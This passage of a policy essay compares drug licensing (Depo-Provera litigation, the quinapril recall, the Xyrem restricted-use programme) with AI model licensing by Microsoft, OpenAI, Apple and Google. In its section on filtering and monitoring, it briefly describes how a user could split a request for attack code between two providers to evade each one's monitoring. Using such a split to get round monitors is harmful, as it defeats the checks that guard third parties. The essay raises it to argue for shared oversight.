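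The protection has limits. In 2016 a federal judge in South Carolina dismissed warning claims against a distributor of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, but indicated that claims about the distributor's own advertising might survive. A distributor chooses its advertisements, and FDA's control over the label does not prevent it from making them accurate. For contamination, many states have traditionally let an injured buyer sue any commercial seller of a defective product without proving fault, though a number have since passed laws to protect sellers who had no part in the defect. In some states, a distributor could therefore be liable for a contaminated vial even if it did not cause the contamination.

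### FDA's refusal and Pfizer's settlement

Pfizer held the approval, so under *Levine* it seemed open to state-law claims for failure to warn. But Pfizer had asked FDA for permission to warn about meningiomas, and FDA had refused.

Pfizer said in court filings that it first learned of a possible link between Depo-Provera and meningioma in 2023, according to Black Belt News Network's *FDA Adds Brain Tumor Warning to Depo-Provera Birth Control Shot*. Early in 2024 it asked FDA to add a warning to the shot and to two pills with much lower doses of the same active ingredient, medroxyprogesterone acetate. FDA refused, saying the available observational studies alone did not support a warning on products containing that ingredient, according to the news report *FDA approves label change for Depo-Provera, adding brain tumor warning*. A law-firm timeline, PMKM's *Pfizer Updates Depo-Provera Warning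 Labels Following Brain Tumor Reports*, dates the refusal to November 2024 and adds that FDA invited Pfizer to resubmit. Two months before the refusal, the European Medicines Agency had required a meningioma warning on Depo-Provera in Europe.

Pfizer submitted a revised request on 12 June 2025, and FDA approved the warning for Depo-Provera and Depo-SubQ Provera 104 on 12 December. *New Warning for Injectable Medroxyprogesterone* (2026), in the prescribing journal *The Medical Letter*, describes two of the studies behind the warning. One compared 18,061 women who had had surgery for a meningioma with 90,305 women who had not. About 0.04% of the surgery group, only a handful of women, had used the injection for more than a year, against 0.01% of the others.

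The other study followed more than ten million women. Those who had used the injection for more than four years, or who were 31 or older, developed meningiomas at a rate of 7.39 per 100,000 a year, against 3.05 in the comparison group. If the drug caused the whole difference, it would account for about four extra cases a year among every 100,000 such women. Both studies were observational, so neither could rule out that some other difference between users and non-users explained the result. FDA had raised this objection in 2024.

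Epocrates' *FDA adds brain tumor warning to Depo-Provera label* reports that FDA approved the warning as a supplement to application 020246. Greenstone and Prasco had both sold the unbranded injection under that application, so the warning reached the authorised generic without Prasco having to apply for anything. Makers of ordinary generics had to change their own labels to match.

In August 2025 Pfizer asked Judge Rodgers to end the litigation on pre-emption grounds. A spokesperson said that FDA's refusal had "precluded Pfizer from changing the Depo-Provera label". *Rheinfrank v. Abbott* (2017), one of the rulings on Bexis's list, supports this argument. In that case, over the epilepsy drug Depakote, a federal appeals court treated two FDA refusals after the plaintiff had taken the drug as evidence that FDA would have refused earlier too, when it had even less data. By the same reasoning,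 if FDA found the evidence on meningiomas too weak in 2024, it would have been unlikely to accept a warning in 2010.

The plaintiffs could reply that FDA had refused a different warning from the one they wanted. Pfizer's proposal had covered both the injection and low-dose pills, for which the evidence was weaker, and FDA agreed once the warning was confined to the injection. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2019, after FDA had turned down a warning about "stress fractures" from an osteoporosis drug and the patients had suffered a much more serious kind of break. It held that a company relying on a refusal must show that it had fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA had said it would not approve such a warning. But the study of ten million women came out in 2025, after FDA refused Pfizer's proposal, so Pfizer could answer that FDA may have changed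 its mind because the evidence had improved.

Judge Rodgers heard argument on 29 September 2025, before FDA approved the warning. *Pretrial Order No. 30* (2026), issued in January, set a timetable for further written argument on what the approval meant. She intended her ruling to apply to every case, so a victory for Pfizer would have ended the whole litigation. "If preemption is successful, then there is no case," Mary Davis, a law school dean, said in press coverage quoted by the plaintiffs' firm Wisner Baum. The women would have had nobody to sue over the missing warning, because the distributors could not change the label and a ruling for Pfizer would have meant that FDA would have stopped Pfizer from changing it.

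Judge Rodgers has not ruled on pre-emption. The lawyers announced a settlement in principle on 15 June 2026, and she postponed her decision because of it in *Pretrial Order No. 30A* (2026). Pfizer and two subsidiaries, Pharmacia LLC and Pharmacia & Upjohn, entered the final agreement, dated 22 July 2026, without admitting fault. It offers most of the women, including many who had sued in New York's state courts, a chance to resolve their claims.

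On 10 August, Judge Rodgers counted 6,289 pending cases in *Case Management Order No. 14* (2026). She described them as cases about injections made by Pfizer and its subsidiaries, "including ... any authorized generic versions". This suggests that a woman who had received only Prasco's or Greenstone's version could join the settlement on the same terms as one who had received the brand. No distributor was a party to the settlement.

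Women had until 30 November 2026 to register for the settlement. Those who are ineligible or decline can go on suing, but they must first produce expert reports and attend mediation. The first trial had been due on 7 December 2026, but Judge Rodgers suspended most proceedings while the parties carried out the settlement. Mealey's *Depo-Provera MDL Judge Grants Motion For New Pilot Cases* (2026) reports that she let Pfizer replace the five original test cases with three new ones. She could still rule on pre-emption in one of the new cases.

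A settlement without an admission of liability is weak evidence about the law, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of defending thousands of cases. But this one does show that Pfizer offered money for injuries from a drug that other companies had sold under their own names, and that it did so after those companies had left the case.

### Patients who took a rival's copy

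An authorised generic looks better for patients than an ordinary one. Suppose three women develop the same tumour after years of injections. One received Depo-Provera, one received Prasco's version, and one received an ordinary generic that another company made under its own approval. Pfizer made the first two women's injections and wrote their warnings, so both women can sue Pfizer. *Mensing* bars the third woman from suing the generic company over its warning. In most states she cannot sue Pfizer either, because it did not make her injections.

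*Prescription for Fairness* (Rostron 2011) described an earlier form of this gap a few months before the Supreme Court decided *Mensing*. A doctor reads the brand company's label and advertising and writes a prescription, and the pharmacist fills it with a generic. The brand company could avoid liability because it had not supplied the drug, and the generic company could avoid it because it had not supplied the information the doctor relied on. A federal appeals court had protected brand companies in this way in *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994), and almost every court followed it until 2008, when a California appeals court held in *Conte v. Wyeth* that a brand company could be liable to someone who took a generic.

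Rostron thought that *Conte* was right about the brand company but wrong to let the generic company escape liability. He proposed that the generic company should pay first, since it had profited from selling the drug that caused the injury, and that the brand company should pay if the generic company could not. *Mensing* largely ruled out making the generic company pay for failures to warn.

In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), California's highest court considered the case of twins allegedly injured before birth by a generic asthma drug. Their mother had taken it to delay labour, a use that FDA had not approved. The court held that Novartis, a former maker of the brand, could owe the twins a duty because a poor warning on the brand's label would foreseeably reach people who took generics, which had to copy that label. It added that only the brand company had "the practical and legal ability to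 warn about product risks". Although Novartis had sold the brand, it could still be liable if the injury was foreseeable while it held the approval.

Few courts have gone so far. Massachusetts accepted a narrower version in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018). There, a brand company is liable to generic users only if it was reckless, for instance by deliberately leaving out a warning of a deadly risk. West Virginia rejected the idea the same year in *McNair v. Johnson & Johnson*, refusing to hold a company liable for a competitor's product. According to Law360, the West Virginia court noted that every federal appeals court to consider the idea had rejected it.

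The objection in *McNair* has some merit for an ordinary generic, but it doesn't apply to an authorised one. A brand company earns nothing from a rival's copy and has no say in how the rival makes it, so a duty to that rival's customers could last for decades without any income to pay for it. Pfizer, however, made the unbranded injection, chose who would sell it and presumably earned money from each dose. A patient who received it did not need the California rule, because she could sue Pfizer as the maker of the drug she had taken.

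### When the licensee also shapes the product

In these cases, liability has tended to depend much more on who controlled the product and its warnings than on whose name was on the packet. A licensee that resold hosted access to an AI model and changed only the name would be in much the same position as Prasco, because the developer would still control the model.

Many licensees would do more than that. A licensee would normally write its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message. It might also choose its own filters and connect the model to tools, which are other programs the model can operate, such as a booking system or a payment account. All of these affect what the product does, whereas a drug distributor doesn't control what its tablets do.

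Suppose a pharmacy chain licenses a model to answer customers' questions about medicines. If the model sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names, whatever instructions it receives, the fault is in the weights and the developer should answer for it. But if the chain uses its system prompt to instruct the model to keep customers shopping and never suggest a doctor, and a customer with chest pain stays at home, the chain should answer for the result because it chose those instructions, just as a drug distributor may have to answer for its own advertising.

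Many real failures would involve both the developer and the chain. The chain might let the model place orders without a pharmacist's check, and the model might then misread a dose and send a customer ten times too much. The error would come from the developer's weights, but it would reach the customer because the chain let the model place orders unchecked. A court could draw on Rostron's proposal and make the chain pay first, because it sold the service and removed the safeguard, and turn to the developer if the chain could not pay. It could also divide the cost between them, particularly if the developer had known about the misreadings and said nothing.

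Courts would need evidence to tell these cases apart. An expert could put the customer's question to the model many times, first with the chain's system prompt and then with the developer's default settings, and compare how often the error appears. A single attempt would prove little because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The expert would also have to know which version of the weights, prompt, filters and tools was running when the customer asked. The women in Florida could look for a drug's name or code in their medical records, but a chatbot's customer has no similar record unless the licensee keeps logs. A licence should therefore require logs and a unique identifying number for each combination of weights and settings.

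Responsibility for warnings is also harder to assign for a model. In the drug cases, the approval holder collected the safety information and controlled the label. A model's developer may learn of a fault from its own tests or from another licensee, but the licensee controls what the customer sees. If the model runs under the licensee's name, the developer may not know who the customers are. Rostron described a similar gap, in which one company holds the information and another deals with the person who needs it. A licence could close this gap by requiring the developer to tell every licensee about a serious fault and each licensee to tell its customers within a fixed time.

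The legal reasoning in *Stevens* would not apply directly to AI licensees. The distributor avoided liability because federal law gave it no power to change the label. A licensee's contract might forbid it to change the developer's filters, but a private contract does not override state law, so the licensee could not plead pre-emption. It could still argue that it had no practical control over the fault. That argument would be reasonable if the licensee had only hosted access, but much weaker if it had received the weights and could have altered the model itself.

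Control of a model can also move after its weights are sold. If the developer issues a corrected version and the licensee keeps running the old one to save money, the licensee should be liable for the injuries the correction would have prevented. Liability is harder to assign when the developer stops supporting the model altogether. In litigation over the painkiller Darvocet, a federal appeals court held in 2014 that a brand company could not be sued over warnings once it had sold its approval, since it could no longer change them. The California decision in *T.H. v. Novartis* allows such suits, at least over dangers that were foreseeable before the sale. That approach seems better suited to weights, because a licensee left with an abandoned model may have neither the duty nor the skill to repair it, whereas the buyer of a drug approval takes on the duty to maintain the label.

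If liability depended only on control, a developer could reduce its exposure by transferring the weights, ending its monitoring and blaming the licensee for any later harm. Drug law prevents the simplest form of this, because a company that appoints a distributor keeps the drug's approval and the duties attached to it. A developer has no such approval, so unless a statute imposes similar duties, a court would have to consider both how much control the developer kept and how much it could reasonably have kept.

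## Recall and restricted use after sale: quinapril and Xyrem

Lawsuits such as those over Depo-Provera come after the injury, but an approval holder can also try to limit harm while a drug is still in pharmacies and homes, even if another company sold it. In 2022 Pfizer recalled a blood-pressure drug containing quinapril, together with its authorised generics. Jazz Pharmaceuticals runs a programme that controls who may prescribe, dispense and receive the narcolepsy drug Xyrem, including the unbranded version that Hikma sells.

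### Recalling quinapril from two sellers

Accuretic combines quinapril, which lowers blood pressure, with a diuretic. Pfizer (2022) announced on 21 March 2022 that some tablets contained too much N-nitroso-quinapril. This impurity is a nitrosamine, a type of chemical that may raise the risk of cancer if people take in too much over a long period. Pfizer recalled six batches of Accuretic and five batches of authorised generics distributed by Greenstone, a company it no longer owned.

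Pfizer probably found the impurity through a laboratory test, though the announcement does not include the method. Reports from patients could hardly have revealed it, because Pfizer knew of no side effects related to the recall, and a slightly higher risk of cancer over many years would not stand out in any one patient.

To identify the affected bottles, Pfizer published each lot's number, expiry date, strength and product code. Greenstone's lot DN6931, for example, contained 20/12.5 mg tablets that expired in March 2023. Its product code began 59762-0220 and the code for Accuretic of the same strength began 0071-0220, differing only in the part that identifies the labeler. A pharmacist could check a bottle against the list without knowing anything about the contract between Pfizer and Greenstone.

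Pfizer wrote to its direct customers and told wholesalers to stop distributing the lots and quarantine their stock. Wholesalers that had resold any had to contact their customers, in what Pfizer called a "sub-recall". Pfizer therefore did not need a list of every pharmacy that held the tablets, as long as each company in the chain knew whom it had supplied. An outside firm, Sedgwick, handled the returns, sending reply cards to businesses and telling patients how to return their tablets for a refund. Patients who were unsure whether they had an affected bottle could ask their pharmacy or doctor. FDA published Pfizer's announcement and sent its own alert, *Quinapril Hydrochloride and Hydrochlorothiazide Tablets by Pfizer*, to patients, health professionals and pharmacies.

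Patients had probably taken most of the older tablets before the recall, because Pfizer had distributed the lots since November 2019 in bottles of 90. Three of the six Accuretic lots were due to expire the next month. Pfizer didn't tell patients to stop treatment at once, because it saw no immediate risk from the impurity and untreated high blood pressure can cause strokes and heart attacks. It advised them to ask their doctors about alternatives.

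The March recall also did not cover every affected product. Pfizer later recalled Accupril lots, which contain quinapril without the diuretic, because of the same impurity. It had continued distributing those lots until April 2022.

### How side-effect reports reach the approval holder

A recall depends on someone discovering the fault, and for many faults the first evidence is a patient's complaint. Suppose a patient taking Greenstone's tablets has a serious reaction that the label does not mention and calls the company named on the bottle. If Greenstone takes the full five days to pass the case to Pfizer, and Pfizer then takes its full 15 days to report it to FDA, FDA will learn of the reaction about 20 days after Greenstone did.

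The delay has a benefit, because Pfizer can compare the case with reports about Accuretic. Two similar reactions among Greenstone's customers might be chance, but with ten more among Accuretic's customers they would look like a pattern. People could also bypass the distributor, because the recall announcement gave the number of Pfizer's drug safety line for side effects from any of the eleven lots, whichever company had sold them, and explained how to report directly to FDA.

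This system still misses a lot, because it relies on patients and doctors to suspect the drug and report it. A restricted-use programme can collect more. Jazz Pharmaceuticals says in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 that its programme for Xyrem and a related drug, Xywav, produces more extensive information about side effects, including deaths, than is generally available for drugs without such a programme. Jazz lists this as a business risk, because FDA could respond by demanding more warnings. A company that monitors its product closely finds more problems with it than a competitor that doesn't, which is a good reason to make monitoring compulsory.

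### How Xyrem reaches a patient

Xyrem treats excessive daytime sleepiness and cataplexy (a sudden loss of muscle control) in people with narcolepsy. Its active ingredient, sodium oxybate, is a form of GHB, a sedative that criminals have used to drug victims of sexual assault. GHB can also slow or stop breathing, especially when taken with alcohol. The FDA approved Xyrem in 2002 on condition that the company restrict its distribution. A 2007 US law turned such arrangements into restricted-use programmes known as REMS.

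Under the programme described in FDA's *Xyrem (sodium oxybate) Information*, a doctor must train and become certified before prescribing the drug, and must agree to screen and counsel patients and report side effects. The doctor then completes an enrolment form with the patient, who signs it to confirm they were counselled. The prescription goes to a specially certified pharmacy, because ordinary retail pharmacies are not allowed to stock Xyrem.

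Before shipping the drug, the pharmacy checks that both doctor and patient are enrolled and that the patient has no other active prescription for it. It also reviews the patient's other medicines and any earlier reports of suspected misuse, and works through a counselling checklist with the patient. It then ships the drug directly to the patient and tracks the parcel. The first shipment is limited to one month's supply, and later ones to three months'.

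The pharmacy must tell Jazz about every possible side effect and any behaviour by a patient or doctor that gives reasonable grounds to suspect abuse or diversion to other people. The pharmacy or the doctor can remove a patient from the programme, but the patient may re-enrol under certain conditions.

In January 2023, Hikma launched an authorised generic of Xyrem without the brand name but under the same Jazz safeguards. According to Hikma (2023), doctors needed the same certification to prescribe it, and the same central pharmacy dispensed it only to patients enrolled in the "XYWAV and XYREM REMS".

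### Who runs the programme and who pays

Jazz is responsible to FDA for the programme and pays Express Scripts, a pharmacy company, to do much of the daily work. A division of Express Scripts has been the only pharmacy for Xyrem since 2002, so Jazz depends on one contractor. Either company can end the agreement on 180 days' notice, and a replacement pharmacy would have to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and be certified under the programme before it could ship the drug.

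Hikma obtained its licence by settling a patent lawsuit with Jazz. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Jazz Pharmaceuticals Reaches Settlement with Hikma Pharmaceuticals Related to Xyrem Patent Litigation* sets out the main terms. Hikma pays Jazz for the drug, plus a royalty on net sales and part of the cost of running the programme and distributing the authorised generic. It could sell the generic for six months at first and for up to five years in total. The companies later extended the term to the end of 2029, though either could give notice to end the agreement from October 2026.

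The royalty rose with Hikma's sales during the first six months, and was to rise substantially if Hikma continued selling beyond a year. The exact rates are confidential, but PYMNTS reports that Jazz received $218 million in royalties from authorised generics of Xyrem in 2024, nearly as much as the $234 million it earned from the brand. Patients and insurers may have saved little at first, because Hikma's list price was less than 15% below Xyrem's.

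Jazz also gave three other generic companies, Amneal, Lupin and Par, the right to sell a limited volume of the drug from July 2023 to the end of 2025. Only Amneal used this right. Its cap for each six-month period was a low single-digit percentage of Xyrem's historical sales. Jazz's annual report mentions no such cap for Hikma, but a royalty that rises with sales also gives a distributor less reason to expand.

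Jazz could enforce a volume limit easily because it supplied the drug. A developer could do the same with hosted access by limiting how many tokens a reseller may buy, but not with weights it had already transferred.

Hikma may also launch an ordinary generic under its own approval, but it would then lose the right to sell the authorised one. It would have to set up its own restricted-use programme or join another company's. Relying on Jazz's programme avoids that work, but it means Hikma's sales pass through a system run by a competitor.

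### The charge that safety rules kept rivals out

Insurers and other buyers accused Jazz of using the programme to delay cheaper versions of Xyrem. Much of the evidence comes from an FDA memorandum, *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS* (Sharp, 2017). Sharp, an official in FDA's Office of Generic Drugs, described how Jazz changed its position on using a single pharmacy.

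In August 2009 Jazz asked FDA to let several certified pharmacies dispense Xyrem. It argued that this would "increase patient access without compromising patient safety". It also proposed using several pharmacies for a fibromyalgia version of the drug. FDA received the first application for an ordinary generic in July 2010, from Roxane, which later became part of Hikma. Early in 2011 Jazz dropped its proposal and returned to a single pharmacy. By then it had listed patents on the distribution system with FDA.

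FDA told Jazz in 2012 that the restriction to one pharmacy was unnecessary, and in December 2013 ordered Jazz to remove it. Jazz appealed, saying the change would put patients and others at risk. But at a meeting in August 2014, a Jazz representative accepted that two or more specialist pharmacies might be able to prevent misuse. FDA approved the single pharmacy in February 2015, partly because the dispute was taking up so much staff time, but wrote that its decision "should not be construed or understood as agreement with Jazz". No other restricted-use programme at the time had such a limit.

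Jazz had a separate dispute with the makers of ordinary generics, which by law had to share a programme with Jazz unless FDA waived the requirement. Roxane first contacted Jazz about this in October 2012. Three years later the companies still disagreed about voting. The generic companies wanted one vote each, while Jazz wanted decisions by consensus until the shared programme was running. Each side accused the other of stalling, and Sharp wrote that FDA had no effective way to make them agree. In January 2017 FDA waived the requirement and approved Roxane's generic with a separate programme that could use several pharmacies.

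In *In re Xyrem (Sodium Oxybate) Antitrust Litigation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether the buyers' claims should go to a jury. Jazz argued that using a single pharmacy had been a condition of Xyrem's approval in 2002, that the drug's boxed warning mentioned the arrangement, and that FDA had approved it again in 2015. It also argued that failing to agree on a shared programme with competitors did not break competition law. Finally, it said the programme had not delayed Hikma, because Hikma would not have risked launching before 2017, while it could still lose the patent case and owe ruinous damages.

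The judge left these questions to a jury. He thought a jury could reasonably doubt the safety argument, given Jazz's earlier position. He also noted evidence that Jazz had seen the shared programme as a useful barrier to generics. He called the question of whether Hikma would have launched sooner "a close one". He let the buyers argue that the rising royalty was a disguised promise not to launch another unbranded version. The settlement openly barred Jazz from licensing such a version to anyone else for Hikma's first six months.

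Jazz and Hikma settled the case without a jury verdict. *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in Jazz's 2025 accounts, records a $145 million settlement with one class of buyers, in which Jazz denied wrongdoing. Resolving all the claims cost Jazz $233.5 million that year. Hikma paid the same class another $50 million, according to MLex's *Jazz, Hikma, class plaintiffs get final settlement nod* (2025).

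The buyers' account of the programme is plausible, but it can explain only part of the delay. Roxane's generic had FDA approval and its own programme from January 2017, yet Hikma sold no version of Xyrem until 2023. The patent settlement probably explains those six years.

The dispute also shows that safety doesn't require a single operator. FDA concluded that the separate programme for generics was designed to be as safe as Jazz's. Pharmacies in that programme share a checking system, and before dispensing they must also contact Jazz's programme to check for overlapping prescriptions and for people removed over suspected misuse. The two programmes exchange this information in both directions, so someone removed from one cannot simply apply to the other.

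### Most drugs have no such controls

Jazz's power over Xyrem is unusual. FDA decides which uses a company may put on a drug's label and promote, but doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for any other use, which is called off-label prescribing. The maker has no say in this and usually doesn't learn of it, because it sells to wholesalers and does not see individual prescriptions.

Jazz's annual report says that doctors treating narcolepsy often prescribe antidepressants for mild cataplexy, although FDA has not approved them for it, and may prescribe stimulants off-label for daytime sleepiness. The companies that make those drugs cannot reject the prescriptions. Nothing in Pfizer's recall suggests that the company knew why any patient was taking Accuretic, or could have stopped a doctor from prescribing it for something other than high blood pressure.

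Even the Xyrem programme controls who prescribes and receives the drug more than what it is used for. It verifies the identities of the doctor and patient, checks for dangerous drug combinations, and monitors for misuse. But none of the requirements on FDA's list limits a certified doctor to the diagnoses on the label, so a doctor who has completed the training could apparently still prescribe the drug off-label.

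Usage controls are therefore the exception in drug licensing, and those that exist tend to come from the regulator. Under its licence, Hikma sells through Jazz's programme because FDA requires such a programme for the drug, whoever sells it. FDA can enforce these programmes with fines, seizures, court orders and, ultimately, withdrawal of the approval. An AI developer that wants similar controls must write them into a contract, and its main remedies would be to sue the licensee or end the licence.

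### What an AI licence would need

Pfizer could recall eleven specific lots because its records showed where each numbered lot had gone. A developer would need a similar inventory of its weights, showing which version each licensee holds, on which machines, and since when. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file, could serve as the lot number. But even a small change to the file produces a different hash. If a licensee compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware, or retrains it on its own data, the new file will not match the inventory and may still contain the original fault. The licence should therefore require licensees to register every altered copy and the version it came from. A licensee that may pass the weights on should also keep a list of recipients, so that a sub-recall can reach them.

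Gaps in this inventory would matter more than they do for drugs, because tablets are used up or expire, while a forgotten copy of the weights on a backup drive could still work years later. A licensee could also return a file and keep a copy, which a pharmacy can't do with a bottle of tablets. The developer would therefore need a signed statement that the licensee had deleted every copy, and probably a right to inspect the machines.

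The five-day limit for drug distributors is a reasonable starting point for a licensee's reports of serious incidents, though a fault that attackers are already exploiting would need a report within hours. The licence would have to define a serious incident, which might include dangerous medical advice, a leak of customers' data, or a reliable way round the model's filters. Hospitals and banks could not send whole conversations to the developer, but they could send the version number, the settings and an anonymised description, and keep the full log in case an investigator needs it.

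Incident reports would miss some faults. Suppose a bank uses a licensed model to assess loan applications, and the model rejects applicants from one region slightly too often. No single applicant could tell, just as no single patient could have detected the impurity in Accuretic. The developer would have to find such faults through its own tests or by examining figures from many licensees. When it found one, it should also test related models trained on the same data, because they may have the same fault.

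A stop order would be harder to carry out than Pfizer's instruction to quarantine a few bottles. A wholesaler can put a box aside and keep trading, but a company that has built its customer service on a model may have to shut that service down, so it would have a strong reason to delay or dispute the order. The licence should set a deadline, name someone who can act at any hour, and require a practice run at least once a year. It should also require a replacement to be kept ready, such as an earlier version of the model, because stopping a model that helps a hospital sort emergency patients could do more harm than the fault. In some cases the developer could order a smaller change, such as disconnecting one tool. Unless the installation includes a technical cut-off, all of these measures depend on the licensee's cooperation.

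The developer should be able to use the stop order only for safety or security faults. Otherwise it could threaten to shut down a licensee during a royalty dispute.

Verifying users is the most expensive of these requirements. Jazz counted about 16,175 patients taking Xywav at the end of 2025, few enough for pharmacists to speak to each of them. A developer could not do this for everyone who uses a popular chatbot, and most uses would not justify it. US law requires a restriction on a drug to be necessary for safe use, proportionate to a specific serious risk, and not unduly burdensome for patients. A similar rule for AI models might mean verifying only people who want help with work such as finding security flaws in software or studying dangerous viruses.

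Those users could start with a small allowance and receive more after a period without problems, much as Xyrem patients receive one month's supply before they can receive three. Licensees would need to share the names of people they had banned, so that someone banned by one could not move to another. Banned users would need a way to appeal. Licensees would also have to monitor use, because verification would reveal little about what a person does with the model. A qualified security researcher, for example, could use it to attack a company.

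The Xyrem dispute is a good reason not to let the developer alone decide who qualifies. A developer that also sells directly to customers could learn who its licensee's customers are, or reject them on safety grounds and then offer to serve them itself. An independent body could check customers under published rules, with the developer and its licensees sharing the cost. That body would also need to keep each company's customer list from the others.

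## Companies that run another developer's model: Microsoft with OpenAI, Apple with Google

OpenAI and Google already let other companies build products on their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, and Apple has rebuilt its Siri assistant around models based on Google's Gemini. The contracts are private, so most of what outsiders know comes from announcements, technical documents and press reports.

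Six questions help show how closely the two AI deals resemble an authorised generic: who holds a copy of the weights, who filters and monitors use, who may alter the model, whose name customers see, who pays whom, and who is responsible for harm.

### How the two deals came about

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models, for use in products such as the Copilot assistant. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, was also the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to call a model. The contract ran to 2030.

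According to OpenAI (2025), a new agreement in October 2025 extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The rights include models built after OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence, but only "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what would count as appropriate. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

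The companies changed the terms again six months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that its licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

Apple already had its own models, but its work on a better Siri had been delayed. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). In June, Apple presented five models and a new assistant called Siri AI. Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that by November the assistant's server costs had begun to appear in the accounts of Apple's services business.

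### Who holds the weights

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights, the model architecture, and the code for running a model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). Microsoft can therefore run and modify a finished model, but it will eventually lose access to OpenAI's methods for making the next one. These rights are still much broader than those a drug distributor usually gets.

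Research also includes models OpenAI intends only for internal use, so Microsoft's rights to those end sooner. That could matter a lot if OpenAI decides its strongest models are too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

Microsoft says in its data-privacy terms for Azure that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment, where they do not interact with ChatGPT or any other service OpenAI operates, so the arrangement involves a transfer of model weights.

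Apple's arrangement is more complicated because its five models run in three places. Apple says two run on its customers' devices, one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and the other with 20 billion, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Two more, one for general requests and one for images, run on servers with Apple's own chips. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. The Next Web reports that it is a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

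Apple therefore runs four of the models without Google, and recent iPhones contain at least one of them. Google owns the servers that run the fifth, but Apple controls the software on them. These servers are part of Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple built in 2024 to process requests too demanding for a phone without letting anyone read them.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how this works on another company's hardware. Each server must prove which software it is running, and an Apple device will trust it only if Apple has cryptographically approved that software. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that an attacker could use to steal data, the proof must use security hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so that compromising one supplier is not enough to make a tampered server pass. Apple planned to phase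 in the full protections during the summer of 2026.

The location of the weights therefore does not reliably show who controls the model. Google could presumably switch off the machines that run Cloud Pro, but Apple designed the system so that Google could not read a request or change the software unnoticed. It is unclear whether Google keeps a copy of the finished weights, or what it could do with one.

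### Who filters and monitors use

On Azure, Microsoft's classifiers check each prompt and answer for harmful content as the model runs, and block material above a set threshold. Microsoft says the classifiers sort the content into categories of harm and assign each a severity level.

A separate system looks for patterns across many requests that suggest a customer is breaking Microsoft's code of conduct. If it finds one, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review, usually by another AI model and if necessary by Microsoft staff. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those staff are located there. Microsoft can limit or suspend a customer's access.

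OpenAI takes no part in this. Microsoft promises in its terms that OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts and answers and cannot use them to improve its models. A hospital or bank may well insist on this promise, but it means OpenAI cannot directly see how Azure's customers use its models.

Someone planning an attack on a company's network could request half of the code through ChatGPT and the other half through Azure. Each half might look harmless. OpenAI can see only the first and Microsoft only the second, so neither has much reason to investigate. The two Xyrem programmes close a similar gap by checking each other's records. Microsoft's public terms describe no such exchange with OpenAI, though the companies' private contract may provide for one.

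Some customers have even less supervision because Microsoft lets them, once approved, opt out of having their prompts stored and read by staff. Automated checks may continue, and if they detect severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again or face limits on access. This is a sensible compromise for a law firm with confidential files, but it depends on Microsoft approving the right customers.

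Apple (2026) says that Private Cloud Compute does not store users' personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple. Apple therefore cannot look back over a month of conversations to find someone who is slowly assembling a dangerous recipe. It has to rely on measures that work before release or during a request, including further training in several languages, separate guardrail models for particular languages, and tests in which native speakers try to provoke harmful answers.

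Outside researchers can inspect the software to check the privacy promise, but this does little to show whether the models are safe, because a system can keep every conversation secret and still give dangerous advice.

Pictures that users generate or edit with Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, carry one of Google's own safeguards, a hidden watermark called SynthID. Such a watermark suits a licensing deal because it helps people identify AI-made pictures without giving the developer access to anyone's conversations.

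### Who may alter the model

Both AI deals allow far bigger changes than the new packaging of an authorised generic.

Azure's customers can fine-tune some of OpenAI's models on their own examples. Microsoft reserves each fine-tuned model for the customer that made it, tests it for harmful responses, and records only whether it is fit to deploy. OpenAI appears to have no role in that judgement, even though the fine-tuned model is still largely its work.

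Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models. OpenAI described these limits as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they would not have restricted Microsoft much at first. By contrast, some of the drug contracts in the FTC's study barred the distributor from competing in this way.

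The April 2026 announcement does not mention the computing limits, the safety guardrails or the expert panel. Payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, which removes one reason for having a panel. But outsiders cannot tell whether the computing limits and guardrails still apply. The guardrails are the only safety condition on Microsoft's licence that the companies have made public.

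Apple made the deal in order to alter the model. All five models began from a common foundation, and Apple then trained them for different hardware and tasks. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said at a press event in June that the four smaller models used proprietary data and had been refined with outputs from Google's best Gemini models (9to5Mac, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). This is distillation, which a developer would normally want to forbid. Google presumably accepted it because Apple was paying, and perhaps because models built for Apple's chips are of little use to anyone else.

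It is unclear how much of Gemini each model contains. The January statement says the models are based on Gemini, while Apple's June announcement calls them "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". The larger of the two device models uses a design based on a technique from Apple's own researchers, so Gemini may have been used mainly as a teacher model, whose outputs help train the new one. Cloud Pro is probably much closer to Gemini. Subramanya said its quality was similar to that of Google's best models.

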